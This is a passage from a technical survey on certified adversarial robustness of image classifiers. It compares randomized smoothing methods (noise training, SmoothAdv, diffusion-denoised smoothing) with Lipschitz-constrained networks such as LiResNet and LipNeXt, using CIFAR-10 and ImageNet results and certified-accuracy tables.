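Noise shrinks a class's region when the boundary curves around it. Mohapatra and colleagues analyse a class whose region is a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, so once σ exceeds about ρ/√d, most noisy copies of even the central picture land outside the ball. With two classes, the smoothed classifier then never returns that label. For a ball of radius 1, they calculated that this happens at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and 0.141 in fifty. A cone-shaped region survives, but its tip recedes by a distance proportional to σ.

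They conclude that if a class's region lies within the volume spanned by the training pictures, no picture in it can have a certificate at σ ≥ 0.708, whatever the dimension. Networks trained with noise do not meet this condition. All possible CIFAR-10 pictures fit in a ball of radius 28, but at σ = 1 the noise alone has a typical length of 55, so nearly every noisy copy lies outside that ball. Cohen and colleagues' classifier is still right on 47% of pictures at this noise level, so its regions must extend far beyond the pictures.

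However, accuracy does differ between classes, which an overall figure conceals. Mohapatra and colleagues' classifier recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars at σ = 0.12, and 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1.

### Does the cost grow with the size of the picture?

Several papers argue that smoothing suffers from a "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the number of colour values in a picture, d, grows. The strongest results concern measures of change other than L2. The Lp length of a change δ is (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove for a broad class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable radius falls in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2, which gives 1/√d for L∞. At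 p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the dependence on d disappears.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a matching result for the noise variance. The variance needed in nearly every colour value grows at least as fast as d^(1 − 2/p), which is again constant at p = 2 and proportional to d for L∞. An attacker who may change every value by 8 grey levels can produce an L2 change of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With the usual number of samples, an L2 certificate covering those changes needs σ above 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and above 3.2 on ImageNet, which is more than three times the full brightness range.

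Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extend the argument to L2 with bounds that contain a factor of 1/√d. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, quote one of them as

r < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Ψ⁻¹(p_A) is essentially the radius of a ball around zero that contains a share p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel. At p_A = 0.999 the bound is 5.2σ for CIFAR-10 and 5.0σ for ImageNet, both above the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ. The bound that Xia and colleagues plot falls steeply as d grows because they set σ = 1/√d, which shrinks the noise as d increases.

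*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general theorem. If any two images at distance 1 remain distinguishable after the noise is added, then for a given vote share the largest certifiable L2 radius cannot exceed a constant that does not depend on the dimension d. Gaussian noise already has the best possible dependence on dimension, and other spherical noise distributions performed about as well but no better in the paper's CIFAR-10 tests.

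That constant is relative to the distance at which pictures must stay distinguishable, and this distance grows with resolution. Cohen and colleagues make the point with a construction. Take a smoothed classifier for small pictures with noise level σ, and build one for pictures twice as wide and twice as high:

1. Add noise of level 2σ to the large picture.
2. Average each 2×2 block of pixels, which halves the noise to σ.
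3. Give the resulting small picture to the original base classifier.

The votes have the same distribution as before, but the noise level is 2σ, so the certified radius doubles. The large picture has four times as many values, so the radius per value, R/√d, stays the same. Higher resolution therefore allows a larger L2 radius without a larger change per pixel.

Mohapatra and colleagues' results for classifiers trained without noise fit this account. At σ = 0.12, accuracy on the median class fell from 91% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but only from 78% to 52% on ImageNet. The networks and labels also differ, so image size may not explain the whole difference.

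All these limits assume a certificate based only on vote shares. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that uses more information about the base classifier but runs 100 times slower. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes using one noise distribution to gather information and another to smooth. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double-sampling smoothing as another method that might avoid the limits.

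Xia and colleagues instead split each picture into two interleaved halves, smooth each half with its own classifier and add the vote shares. If the correct label gets shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

When the shares are equal, this radius is 41% larger than ordinary smoothing gives at the same σ, because the attacker has to divide the change between the halves. But each classifier sees only half the pixels. If neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, one pixel with noise σ carries as much information as the average of two with noise √2σ, and ordinary smoothing at √2σ gives the same radius. The formula alone therefore doesn't establish an advantage. The evidence for one comes from experiments, in which Xia and colleagues report gains in both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

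### Training the base classifier for noise

Training on clean images alone does not prepare a network for the noisy inputs that smoothing gives it. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a network at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, at least three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy was 10%.

The simplest remedy adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training picture and uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Cohen and colleagues justify this by replacing each vote with p_y, the probability that the network gives the correct label. For any picture x,

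log E[p_y(x + z)] ≥ E[log p_y(x + z)]

The negative of the cross-entropy on noisy pictures is a lower bound on the logarithm of the correct class's average probability over the noise, so reducing that loss raises the bound. The average probability is a smooth stand-in for the vote share. Certified accuracy was highest when the training noise matched the noise used for certification. Training with too little noise did more harm than training with too much.

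Training on several noisy copies of each picture at once gives a better estimate of the average over the noise. In Mohapatra and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.25, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class rose from 55% with one copy to 68% with ten, but fell to 48% with fifty. They attribute the remaining imbalance between classes partly to the loss, which scores each noisy copy separately although only the combined vote matters.

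**Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier.** SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues' 2019 paper, searches within a small radius for the altered picture x′ that maximises

−log( (1/m)·Σ_i p_y(x′ + z_i) )

where z₁ to z_m are noise samples. It then trains the network on noisy copies of x′. The average inside the logarithm is essential. An attack on one noisy copy might find a change that affects only that copy, and the others would outvote it. SmoothAdv looks for a change that lowers the correct label's average probability across all of them. Each search step needs a gradient for every copy, so training takes much longer.

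Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, interpret both noise training and SmoothAdv as ways to reduce the network's slope. They use the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a score h under the noise:

Var[h(x + z)] ≤ σ² · E[‖∇h(x + z)‖²]

A score with a gentler slope varies less between noisy copies of an input. To exploit this, Delattre and colleagues average graded scores instead of counting votes, and they use a statistical bound that tightens when the observed variance is low.

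**Consistency losses.** The inequality behind noise training becomes an equality when the network gives every noisy copy the same probability. Jeong and Shin's consistency loss (2020) pushes the network towards this by penalising the difference between its prediction for each noisy copy and its average prediction, without an adversarial search. The related method of stability training penalises differences between predictions for the clean picture and a noisy copy. Yang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with uniform noise and L1 changes, whose length is the sum of the absolute changes. With it, certified accuracy rose from 55% to 60% at L1 radius 0.5 and from 25% to 39% at L1 radius 4. These figures are not comparable with L2 scores.

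A network can also be too confident about pictures that lie near another class. SmoothMix, a 2021 method, finds an adversarial example for the smoothed classifier and trains on blends of that example and the original picture. The target label becomes less certain as the blend moves away from the original, which discourages high confidence near the decision boundary.

Zhai and colleagues train with a loss that directly rewards a larger certified radius, much as certificate regularization does for Lipschitz networks. Horváth and colleagues average several networks, which makes predictions vary less under noise but requires running every network on every noisy copy of the input.

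### Removing the noise before classifying

The radius formula holds for any base classifier, including one made of two networks in sequence. In 2020, Salman and colleagues placed a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier, whose weights they left unchanged. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy, the classifier labels the result, and the vote proceeds as usual.

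Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Such a model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps, so it has already learned to denoise at a wide range of levels. At step t, its training input has the form

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · z

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. A noisy copy x + sz takes this form if we choose the step at which a_t = 1/(1 + s²) and multiply the copy by √a_t. The model's colour values run from −1 to 1, so s = 2σ. Noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 then correspond to a_t = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and one diffusion model serves all three.

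Carlini and colleagues run the model for a single step at that point to estimate the clean picture. Running all the remaining steps would produce a sharper picture, but the model would have to fill in details that the noise had erased, and some of those details could change the predicted label. The single step gave better certified accuracy and needs far less computation.

No denoiser can recover information that the noise has destroyed. Even the best possible base classifier for noisy images would make mistakes, and a denoiser followed by a classifier can at most match its accuracy. Better denoisers and training methods bring accuracy closer to this limit, but the limit falls as σ grows.

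The 2025 paper *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses one avoidable error. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as ẑ when it was really z, the cleaned picture is

x + σ(z − ẑ)

The classifier therefore receives a picture with a leftover error unlike anything in its original training data. This mismatch is the covariate shift in the paper's title. The method trains the classifier to handle the mismatch, using an adversarial loss that alters the noise rather than the picture. This is less convenient because the classifier needs further training, but the diffusion model can stay as it is.

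### Choosing a noise level for each picture

Another 2025 method, by Sun, Mao and Vechev, targets this trade-off directly. It is also called Dual Randomized Smoothing but is unrelated to Xia and colleagues' method. Standard smoothing has to use the same σ for every image. However, an image close to a decision boundary benefits from low noise, while an easily recognised one can tolerate more and get a larger certified radius.

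Simply letting σ vary with the picture breaks the proof, which compares two noise clouds of the same shape. In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ makes the clouds easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 13.9 at σ = 0.25 and 15.0 at σ = 0.27, each with a spread of only about 0.2. A worst-case base classifier could identify the cloud from the noise length more than 99% of the time and give each cloud a different label. Xia and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Súkeník and colleagues that input-dependent smoothing suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

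Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the noise level σ constant near each picture. A first smoothed classifier sets σ and certifies a radius R₁ within which σ cannot change. A second one labels the picture using that σ and certifies a radius R₂ for the label. Both σ and the label stay fixed within min(R₁, R₂), which is the combined certified radius. The allowed failure probability has to cover both stages, and the extra stage adds about 60% to the computation.

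This removes the need to choose between a classifier for small radii and one for large radii. It cannot make an individual image easier to recognise under heavy noise, so it complements improvements in denoising.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid both training with noise and using a denoiser. But it replaces the actual votes with an approximation, and its bound does not cover the approximation error, so it has not shown that the drawbacks of noise can be avoided.

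### Why smoothing can use a pretrained model

The smoothing proof holds for any base classifier, so an operator can put a denoiser in front of a large classifier that someone else has trained and certify the combination. The operator can later switch to a better classifier and keep the same denoiser. Every noisy copy has to pass through both networks, which adds to the computation needed for certification.

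A Lipschitz certificate depends on the network's weights. Ordinary training doesn't keep the Lipschitz bound small or move the decision boundary away from the images, so a pretrained network would get only negligible certified radii. Adding a 1-Lipschitz layer after it doesn't help, because the overall bound still includes the pretrained part's constant as a factor. The network has to be trained under the Lipschitz constraint to learn its margins.

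Pretrained models can help a Lipschitz network indirectly, by generating or filtering its training images. Smoothing can use the pretrained classifier itself, including what it learned from images outside the benchmark. When smoothing uses such a classifier, higher certified accuracy may therefore come from more training data as well as a better certification method.

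## Which method leads at small and at large radii?

On CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing certifies more images than the best 1-Lipschitz networks at radii of about 0.4 and above, and very probably at 0.25 as well. At 36/255 (0.141), the published results are too close to tell which method leads. CIFAR-10 is the best dataset for this comparison because researchers have tested many networks of both kinds on it, though rarely at the same radii.

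### The first direct comparison

*Recipe* (Hu et al., ICLR 2024) compares its Lipschitz design with nine smoothing results at the four usual smoothing radii. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and its last column lists the radii at which the Lipschitz design scores higher than the method in that row.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Lipschitz design leads at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
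| Lipschitz design (LiResNet with Cholesky layers) | 69.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 | |
| Denoised smoothing with a custom denoiser | 56.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 | all four |
| Noise training | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | all four |
| SmoothAdv, weaker version | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 0.25 |
| SmoothMix | 67.9 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 37.2 | 0.25 |
| Consistency loss | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 | 0.25 |
| DRT | 70.4 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 39.8 | none |
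| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 | none |
| SmoothAdv, stronger version | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 | none |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 | none |

Noise training is Cohen and colleagues' original method from 2019. MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, is a loss that rewards a larger radius. DRT is a method for training ensembles of networks.

Hu and colleagues write that their Lipschitz design outperforms several recent smoothing methods "on some or all certification radii". The claim holds for five of the nine smoothing methods in the table, and the design leads in 11 of the 36 comparisons. It beats the two weakest methods at every radius and three others only at radius 0.25, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

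The Lipschitz design trails the best smoothing score by 9.8 points at radius 0.25, 13.3 at 0.5, 10.2 at 0.75 and 4.7 at 1. It trails diffusion-denoised smoothing by only 0.4 points at radius 1. The gap narrows at radius 1 partly because all the scores are lower there. The Lipschitz design reaches 88% of the best smoothing score at radii 0.25 and 1, and about 80% at 0.5 and 0.75.

### What else differs between the rows

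For the Lipschitz design, the original table lists clean accuracies of 87.0%, 74.3%, 70.0% and 68.1% at the four radii, so each score in that row comes from a different network. No single network is known to certify both 69.5% at radius 0.25 and 35.1% at radius 1. The smoothing rows combine classifiers in the same way.

Clean accuracy also separates the methods that nearly tie at radius 1. Diffusion-denoised smoothing has a certified accuracy of 35.5% at that radius and a clean accuracy of 81.5%, 13.4 points above the Lipschitz network's. DRT has the highest certified accuracy at that radius but a clean accuracy of only 56.1%.

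Each training batch for the Lipschitz design contained 256 real images and 768 generated ones, whereas SmoothMix, MACER and the consistency loss used only the original training set. When Hu and colleagues trained the same design on real images only, its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 fell from 78.1% to 69.2%. If removing the generated images lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 by even a quarter as much, its three narrow wins there would disappear.

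Diffusion-denoised smoothing has the advantage of using a pretrained classifier. Carlini and colleagues used one with 87 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of photographs than CIFAR-10. It labels 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The Lipschitz design used outside images only indirectly, through the classifier that filtered its generated data.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the classifier and how it is trained. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* tests the same smoothing method with ResNet-110, a smaller network without that pretraining. Certified accuracy was 61.4% at radius 0.25 and 23.0% at radius 1. After further training on denoised images, the same network reached 69.6% and 42.8%. The further training added about 8 points at the smallest radius and 20 at the largest, more than most of the gaps between the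 two families.

Several later smoothing papers tested only about 500 images, which gives a standard error of around 2 percentage points. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) used the full test set with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, as Carlini and colleagues had done.

### Smoothing results since then

Three newer smoothing methods have raised the scores that a Lipschitz network has to match.

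The first turns the diffusion model into the classifier. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that can denoise a picture on the assumption that a given label, such as "cat", is correct. The method adds more noise to the picture, denoises it under each of the ten labels and measures the error. It picks the label with the smallest error, because a low error indicates that the picture is likely under that label.

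Chen and colleagues first proved that such a classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant even without smoothing. But the resulting certified radii averaged only 0.156 and cannot exceed 0.39. The researchers therefore adapted the classifier to noisy images and certified it by smoothing, which gave much larger radii.

With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 denoising steps and 10 labels, certifying one picture takes 100 million passes through the network by the paper's formula, but the total given in the paper is ten times that. A version with 100 steps needs a tenth of the computation and lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 82.2% to 80.7%.

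*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) removes the separate denoiser. Its network, rRCM, is first trained to produce similar internal features for the same image at neighbouring noise levels. It is then trained on the labels, with a penalty for inconsistent answers to different noisy copies of the same image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 16 seconds, compared with 52 for diffusion-denoised smoothing on the same hardware.

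The third method is the adversarial training from the covariate-shift paper, which prepares the classifier for the denoiser's worst errors. It again uses ResNet-110.

| Smoothing method | Pictures tested | Noisy copies | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing (2022) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 81.5–91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
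| Diffusion model as classifier (2024) | 512 | 10,000 | 77.3–91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| rRCM (January 2025) | 500 | 100,000 | up to 83.6% | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Covariate-shift training (September 2025) | 500 | 10,000 | 75.2% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The best score in this table is 12.7 points above the *Recipe* design at radius 0.25, 18.5 at 0.5, 12.9 at 0.75 and 11.5 at 1. The gap is still smallest at radius 1, but it has more than doubled there since the 2024 comparison. An 11.5-point difference is about five standard errors for a test on 500 images, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

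The reported clean accuracy of the covariate-shift method is 75.2% at all four radii, which suggests that one classifier produced the whole row. With 10,000 noisy copies, no certificate can exceed 3.20σ, so certifying radius 1 requires σ above 0.25. This explains why the method is comparatively weak at radius 0.25 and strongest at radius 1.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, also lists higher scores of 76% and 81% at a radius of 3, but they do not belong in this ranking because the radii are measured in L1. An attacker limited to an L1 length of 3 has far fewer options than one limited to an L2 length of 3. The bound also leaves out the method's approximation error, as it does for the L2 scores.

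### Comparing LipNeXt with smoothing at different radii

Lipschitz networks have improved too. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated data, has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at radius 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Smoothing papers don't report results at these radii, but their scores at neighbouring radii give upper and lower bounds on the missing values, because certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius.

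LipNeXt's score at 0.25 must therefore be between 68.6% and 81.7%, and a smoothed classifier's score at 108/255 (0.424) must be between its scores at 0.5 and 0.25. The two strongest smoothing methods at small radii each have a clean accuracy of 91.2% listed beside their scores at 0.25 and 0.5, which indicates that each method's two scores came from one classifier.

| Radius | LipNeXt | Diffusion-denoised smoothing | Diffusion model as classifier | What the bounds settle |
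|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.141) | 81.7% | 79.3–91.2% | 82.2–91.2% | undecided |
| 0.25 | 68.6–81.7% | 79.3% | 82.2% | undecided |
| 72/255 (0.282) | 68.6% | 65.5–79.3% | 70.7–82.2% | undecided |
| 108/255 (0.424) | 55.8% | 65.5–79.3% | 70.7–82.2% | smoothing leads |
| 0.5 | at most 55.8% | 65.5% | 70.7% | smoothing leads |

At radii of 108/255 and 0.5, smoothing leads by at least 9.7 points with the older method and 14.9 with the newer one. Sampling error could not plausibly reverse this lead.

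At the three smaller radii, the bounds for diffusion-denoised smoothing overlap with LipNeXt's scores. By its bounds, the diffusion classifier beats LipNeXt at all three, but its lead could be as small as 0.5 points at 36/255 and 0.25, and 2.1 points at 72/255. With 512 test images, its standard error is 1.7 points at a score of 82.2% and 2.0 points at 70.7%, so leads this small could be due to chance.

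The bounds allow LipNeXt to match the 79.3% of diffusion-denoised smoothing at radius 0.25, but this is very unlikely. Its certified accuracy would have to fall by only 2.4 points between 0.141 and 0.25, and then by 10.7 points between 0.25 and 0.282. Linear interpolation between its two reported scores gives about 71.6% at 0.25.

The *Recipe* network's results can be used to check this kind of estimate. Its certified accuracy is 78.1% at 36/255 and 66.6% at 72/255. Linear interpolation between them gives 69.2% at radius 0.25, 0.3 points below the reported 69.5%. If the estimate for LipNeXt is similarly accurate, diffusion-denoised smoothing leads LipNeXt by 7 or 8 points at 0.25, and the diffusion classifier leads it by about 10.

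The same estimation method gives diffusion-denoised smoothing a certified accuracy of about 77.5% at 72/255, 9 points above LipNeXt, and 84.5% at 36/255, only about 3 points above. The 36/255 estimate is the least reliable because it relies on clean accuracy and nobody has published a smoothing score at a nearby radius to check it against.

Researchers have not optimized either method much for a radius of 36/255. Smoothing papers usually use noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a lower level would leave more of the image visible. LipNeXt follows the *Recipe* training settings, which target a radius of 108/255, and training for 36/255 alone might raise the score at that radius. Either change could alter a 3-point difference.

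The bounds also apply only to the published LipNeXt network, and one trained specifically for radius 0.5 could exceed the table's bound there. In the *Recipe* results, linearly extrapolating the curve of the network with 87.0% clean accuracy gives about 46% at radius 0.5, while the network trained for that radius certifies 52.2%, about 6 points more. A similar gain would bring LipNeXt to about 55%, still more than 10 points behind diffusion-denoised smoothing.

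### How much of the gap comes from the certificate?

A Lipschitz network may resist more attacks than its certificate can prove. When Hu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their *Recipe* network at radius 108/255, the network labelled 69.6% of the pictures correctly, although it certified only 53.5%. A tighter certificate might close part of this gap.

A perfect certificate for that network could therefore prove at most 69.6% at this radius. The diffusion classifier already certifies 70.7% at the larger radius of 0.5, and diffusion-denoised smoothing certifies 65.5% there. A better certificate could close much of the gap to diffusion-denoised smoothing at 108/255, but the network itself would also have to become more robust to move clearly ahead.

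### Why Lipschitz scores fall faster

LipNeXt (92.7%) and diffusion-denoised smoothing (91.2%) have almost the same clean accuracy, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls faster as the radius grows. LipNeXt loses between 11 and 13 points for every additional 36/255 of radius, while diffusion-denoised smoothing loses about 7 points per 36/255 up to radius 0.5.

A Lipschitz network's certified accuracy can fall more slowly as the radius grows, but so far only when it starts from a lower accuracy. Networks trained without generated data are the clearest example.

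| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The AOL network loses only about 7.5 points per step, much like diffusion-denoised smoothing. It trails the larger LipNeXt by 13.4 points in clean accuracy but leads it by 5.7 points at a radius of 108/255. By a straight-line estimate, AOL overtakes LipNeXt at a radius of about 0.32. Hu and colleagues describe AOL's lead as a trade-off against clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smaller radii.

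AOL's place at the top is slightly uncertain. The *Recipe* paper lists 51.3% at 108/255 for the largest SLL network, while the LipNeXt paper lists 47.1% for what appears to be the same network. Hu and colleagues found an error in the public SLL code that stopped the layer from being 1-Lipschitz. The lower figure may come from corrected code, but neither paper explains the difference.

These curves differ partly because of the training loss. The AOL network uses a cross-entropy loss with an offset and a temperature. The offset affects how heavily the loss penalizes a wrong prediction relative to a narrow margin.

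Suppose there is one rival label, the temperature is 0.1, and the network misclassifies one picture with a margin of −0.1 and correctly classifies another with a margin of 0.3. With an offset of 0.2, enough to certify a radius of 36/255, the first picture gets 95% of the maximum push towards a larger margin and the second gets 27%, so training concentrates on correcting the mistake. With an offset of 0.6, enough for 108/255, the two get 99.9% and 95%. Training then pushes almost as hard to widen a margin that is already positive as to correct a mistake, and the network gets some difficult pictures wrong as a result.

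A higher temperature has a similar effect. With the offset back at 0.2 and a temperature of 1, the two pictures get 57% and 48% of the maximum push.

LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss, which raises the scores of wrong labels during training but never lifts one from below the correct label's score to above it. When there is only one wrong label, the loss therefore always pushes harder on a misclassified image than on a correctly classified one. This is consistent with LipNeXt's high clean accuracy and the steep fall in its certified accuracy as the radius grows. However, AOL and LipNeXt also differ in layers and size, and no experiment has isolated the effect of the loss.

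The four networks in the *Recipe* comparison share one design and show the same trade-off. As the radius of interest rises from 0.25 to 1, clean accuracy falls from 87.0% to 68.1%.

### More parameters help at small radii, more data at large ones

When trained without generated data, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to robust overfitting, which Prach and Lampert also observed.

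Generated data reversed the loss, adding 3.2 points of clean accuracy to the 256-million-parameter network and 6.0 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. Then doubling the network's size added 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, but less than 1 point at either of the larger radii.

On CIFAR-100, generated data added 7.1, 6.6 and 5.3 points at the same three radii. The gain in points shrinks as the radius grows, but the scores shrink faster, so the relative improvement increases from 16% to 24%.

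In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues suggest that generated pictures help a Lipschitz network because they are easier to classify on average than real ones. On their account, a network trained only on real pictures uses much of its limited capacity on outliers and on pictures close to the boundary, and easier pictures let it learn a boundary with wide margins. Training on generated pictures alone gave 75.4% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 78.1% for a mix of generated and real pictures.

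With generated data, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt beats AOL at every radius, by 21.1 points in clean accuracy and 6.8 points at 108/255. The trade-off between small and large radii therefore isn't fixed, and better data can raise accuracy at all of them. However, AOL's published score comes from training without generated data, so its training approach might still be better at large radii with the same data.

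### How the noise level shapes the smoothing curve

The noise level σ plays the same role in smoothing as the offset and temperature do in Lipschitz training. Sun and colleagues measured its effect with one pretrained denoiser and classifier, so only σ changes between the rows.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
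| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 19.5% | 11.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |

The curve for σ = 0.25 starts highest but drops quickly after radius 0.5. At this noise level, certifying an image at radius 0.75 requires a proven vote share of 99.87%, and 10,000 noisy copies are too few to certify any radius above 0.80, so certified accuracy is zero beyond that. With σ = 0.5, a share of 93.3% is enough for radius 0.75, so this curve overtakes the first at about 0.68 even though its clean accuracy is 13 points lower.

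A Lipschitz network has no such ceiling, because its certificate does not come from a finite sample. Its certified accuracy reaches zero at the radius set by its largest margin. Lai and colleagues observed a limit of 2.0 for training margins, which corresponds to a radius of 1.41.

At the largest radii, a lead on CIFAR-10 means little, because a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10% at any radius. None of the classifiers that Sun and colleagues list stays above 10% beyond radius 1.5. Smoothing papers report scores at radii of 2 and above, where Lipschitz papers report none, but these scores are no better than that 10% baseline.

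### One system for every radius

The best score at each radius overstates what one smoothed classifier can do, because a user who needs certificates at many radii cannot switch classifiers after seeing which radius matters. The dual method of Sun and colleagues, which chooses a noise level for each image, gives an idea of the difference. With further training of the classifier, this single system certifies 57.5% of images at radius 0.25, 45.3% at 0.5, 34.2% at 0.75 and 3.1% at 2.5.

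At radius 0.5, the dual system's certified accuracy is 11.8 points below that of the fixed noise level σ = 0.25. The dual system does better than the best fixed level only from radius 1.75, where both are below 10%. But it avoids the worst result of each fixed level, such as the zero accuracy of σ = 0.25 at radius 1.

Lipschitz networks look much better against this single system. LipNeXt certifies at least 68.6% at radius 0.25, which is 11 points more, with one network and one pass. A user who cares only about radii below 0.5 would still do better with smoothing at σ = 0.25, because that classifier does not have to account for large radii. The dual system also started from a weaker classifier than the best smoothing results. It has not been combined with the diffusion classifier or with covariate-shift training, and either could raise its scores.

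Sun and colleagues also suggest combining the two families, but leave this for future work. A smoothed classifier would route each picture to the certified network that suits it best, which could be a Lipschitz network. The certified radius would be the smaller of the router's radius and the chosen network's. This combination would lose the main practical advantages of a Lipschitz network, since the router's vote needs thousands of passes and makes the final certificate probabilistic.

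## Have Lipschitz networks matched smoothing on ImageNet?

Lipschitz networks remain far behind smoothing on ImageNet. LipNeXt, the strongest of them, has two billion parameters and certifies 22.4% of images at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% in 2019 by smoothing a ResNet-50, a standard network with about 26 million parameters, and Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% in 2022. Smoothing also leads at 36/255, the radius that Lipschitz papers usually report.

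### The Lipschitz record at 36/255

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown any provable defence other than randomized smoothing to be feasible on ImageNet. In their 2023 work on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues explain that Lipschitz networks had been impractical there because orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit into memory with 224×224-pixel images, and local Lipschitz constants took too much time and memory to compute.

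LiResNet avoids both problems. It regularises its convolutions instead of making them orthogonal, and its first layer cuts the image into patches of 14×14 pixels, which leaves a grid of only 16×16 positions. Each patch contains 588 colour values and the network has 588 channels, so this step can keep all the information.

LiResNet certified 35.0% of the validation images at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues call this, to the best of their knowledge, the first deterministic result on ImageNet, but Campbell (2020) had already claimed a deterministic certificate for ImageNet models in *Adversarial Boot Camp*. That certificate relies on an equivalence between training with a regularised loss and averaging over Gaussian noise. A guarantee proved for the Gaussian average applies to a trained network only if the network matches that average closely enough. LiResNet's certificate instead follows from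 a bound on the network's own layers.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | 86 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 2024 | 83 million | 2 million | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
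| LipNeXt, smaller | 2026 | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 2026 | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues left generated images out of the first LiResNet because other researchers had found diminishing returns from them on ImageNet. Those findings concerned accuracy under attack. Generated images later raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, more than the 2.3 points that Lai and colleagues gained from all their design changes. Their own LiResNet baseline scored 35.3%, to which the logit annealing loss added 1.3 points, a pooling step that preserves length added 0.5 and the BRO layers added another 0.5.

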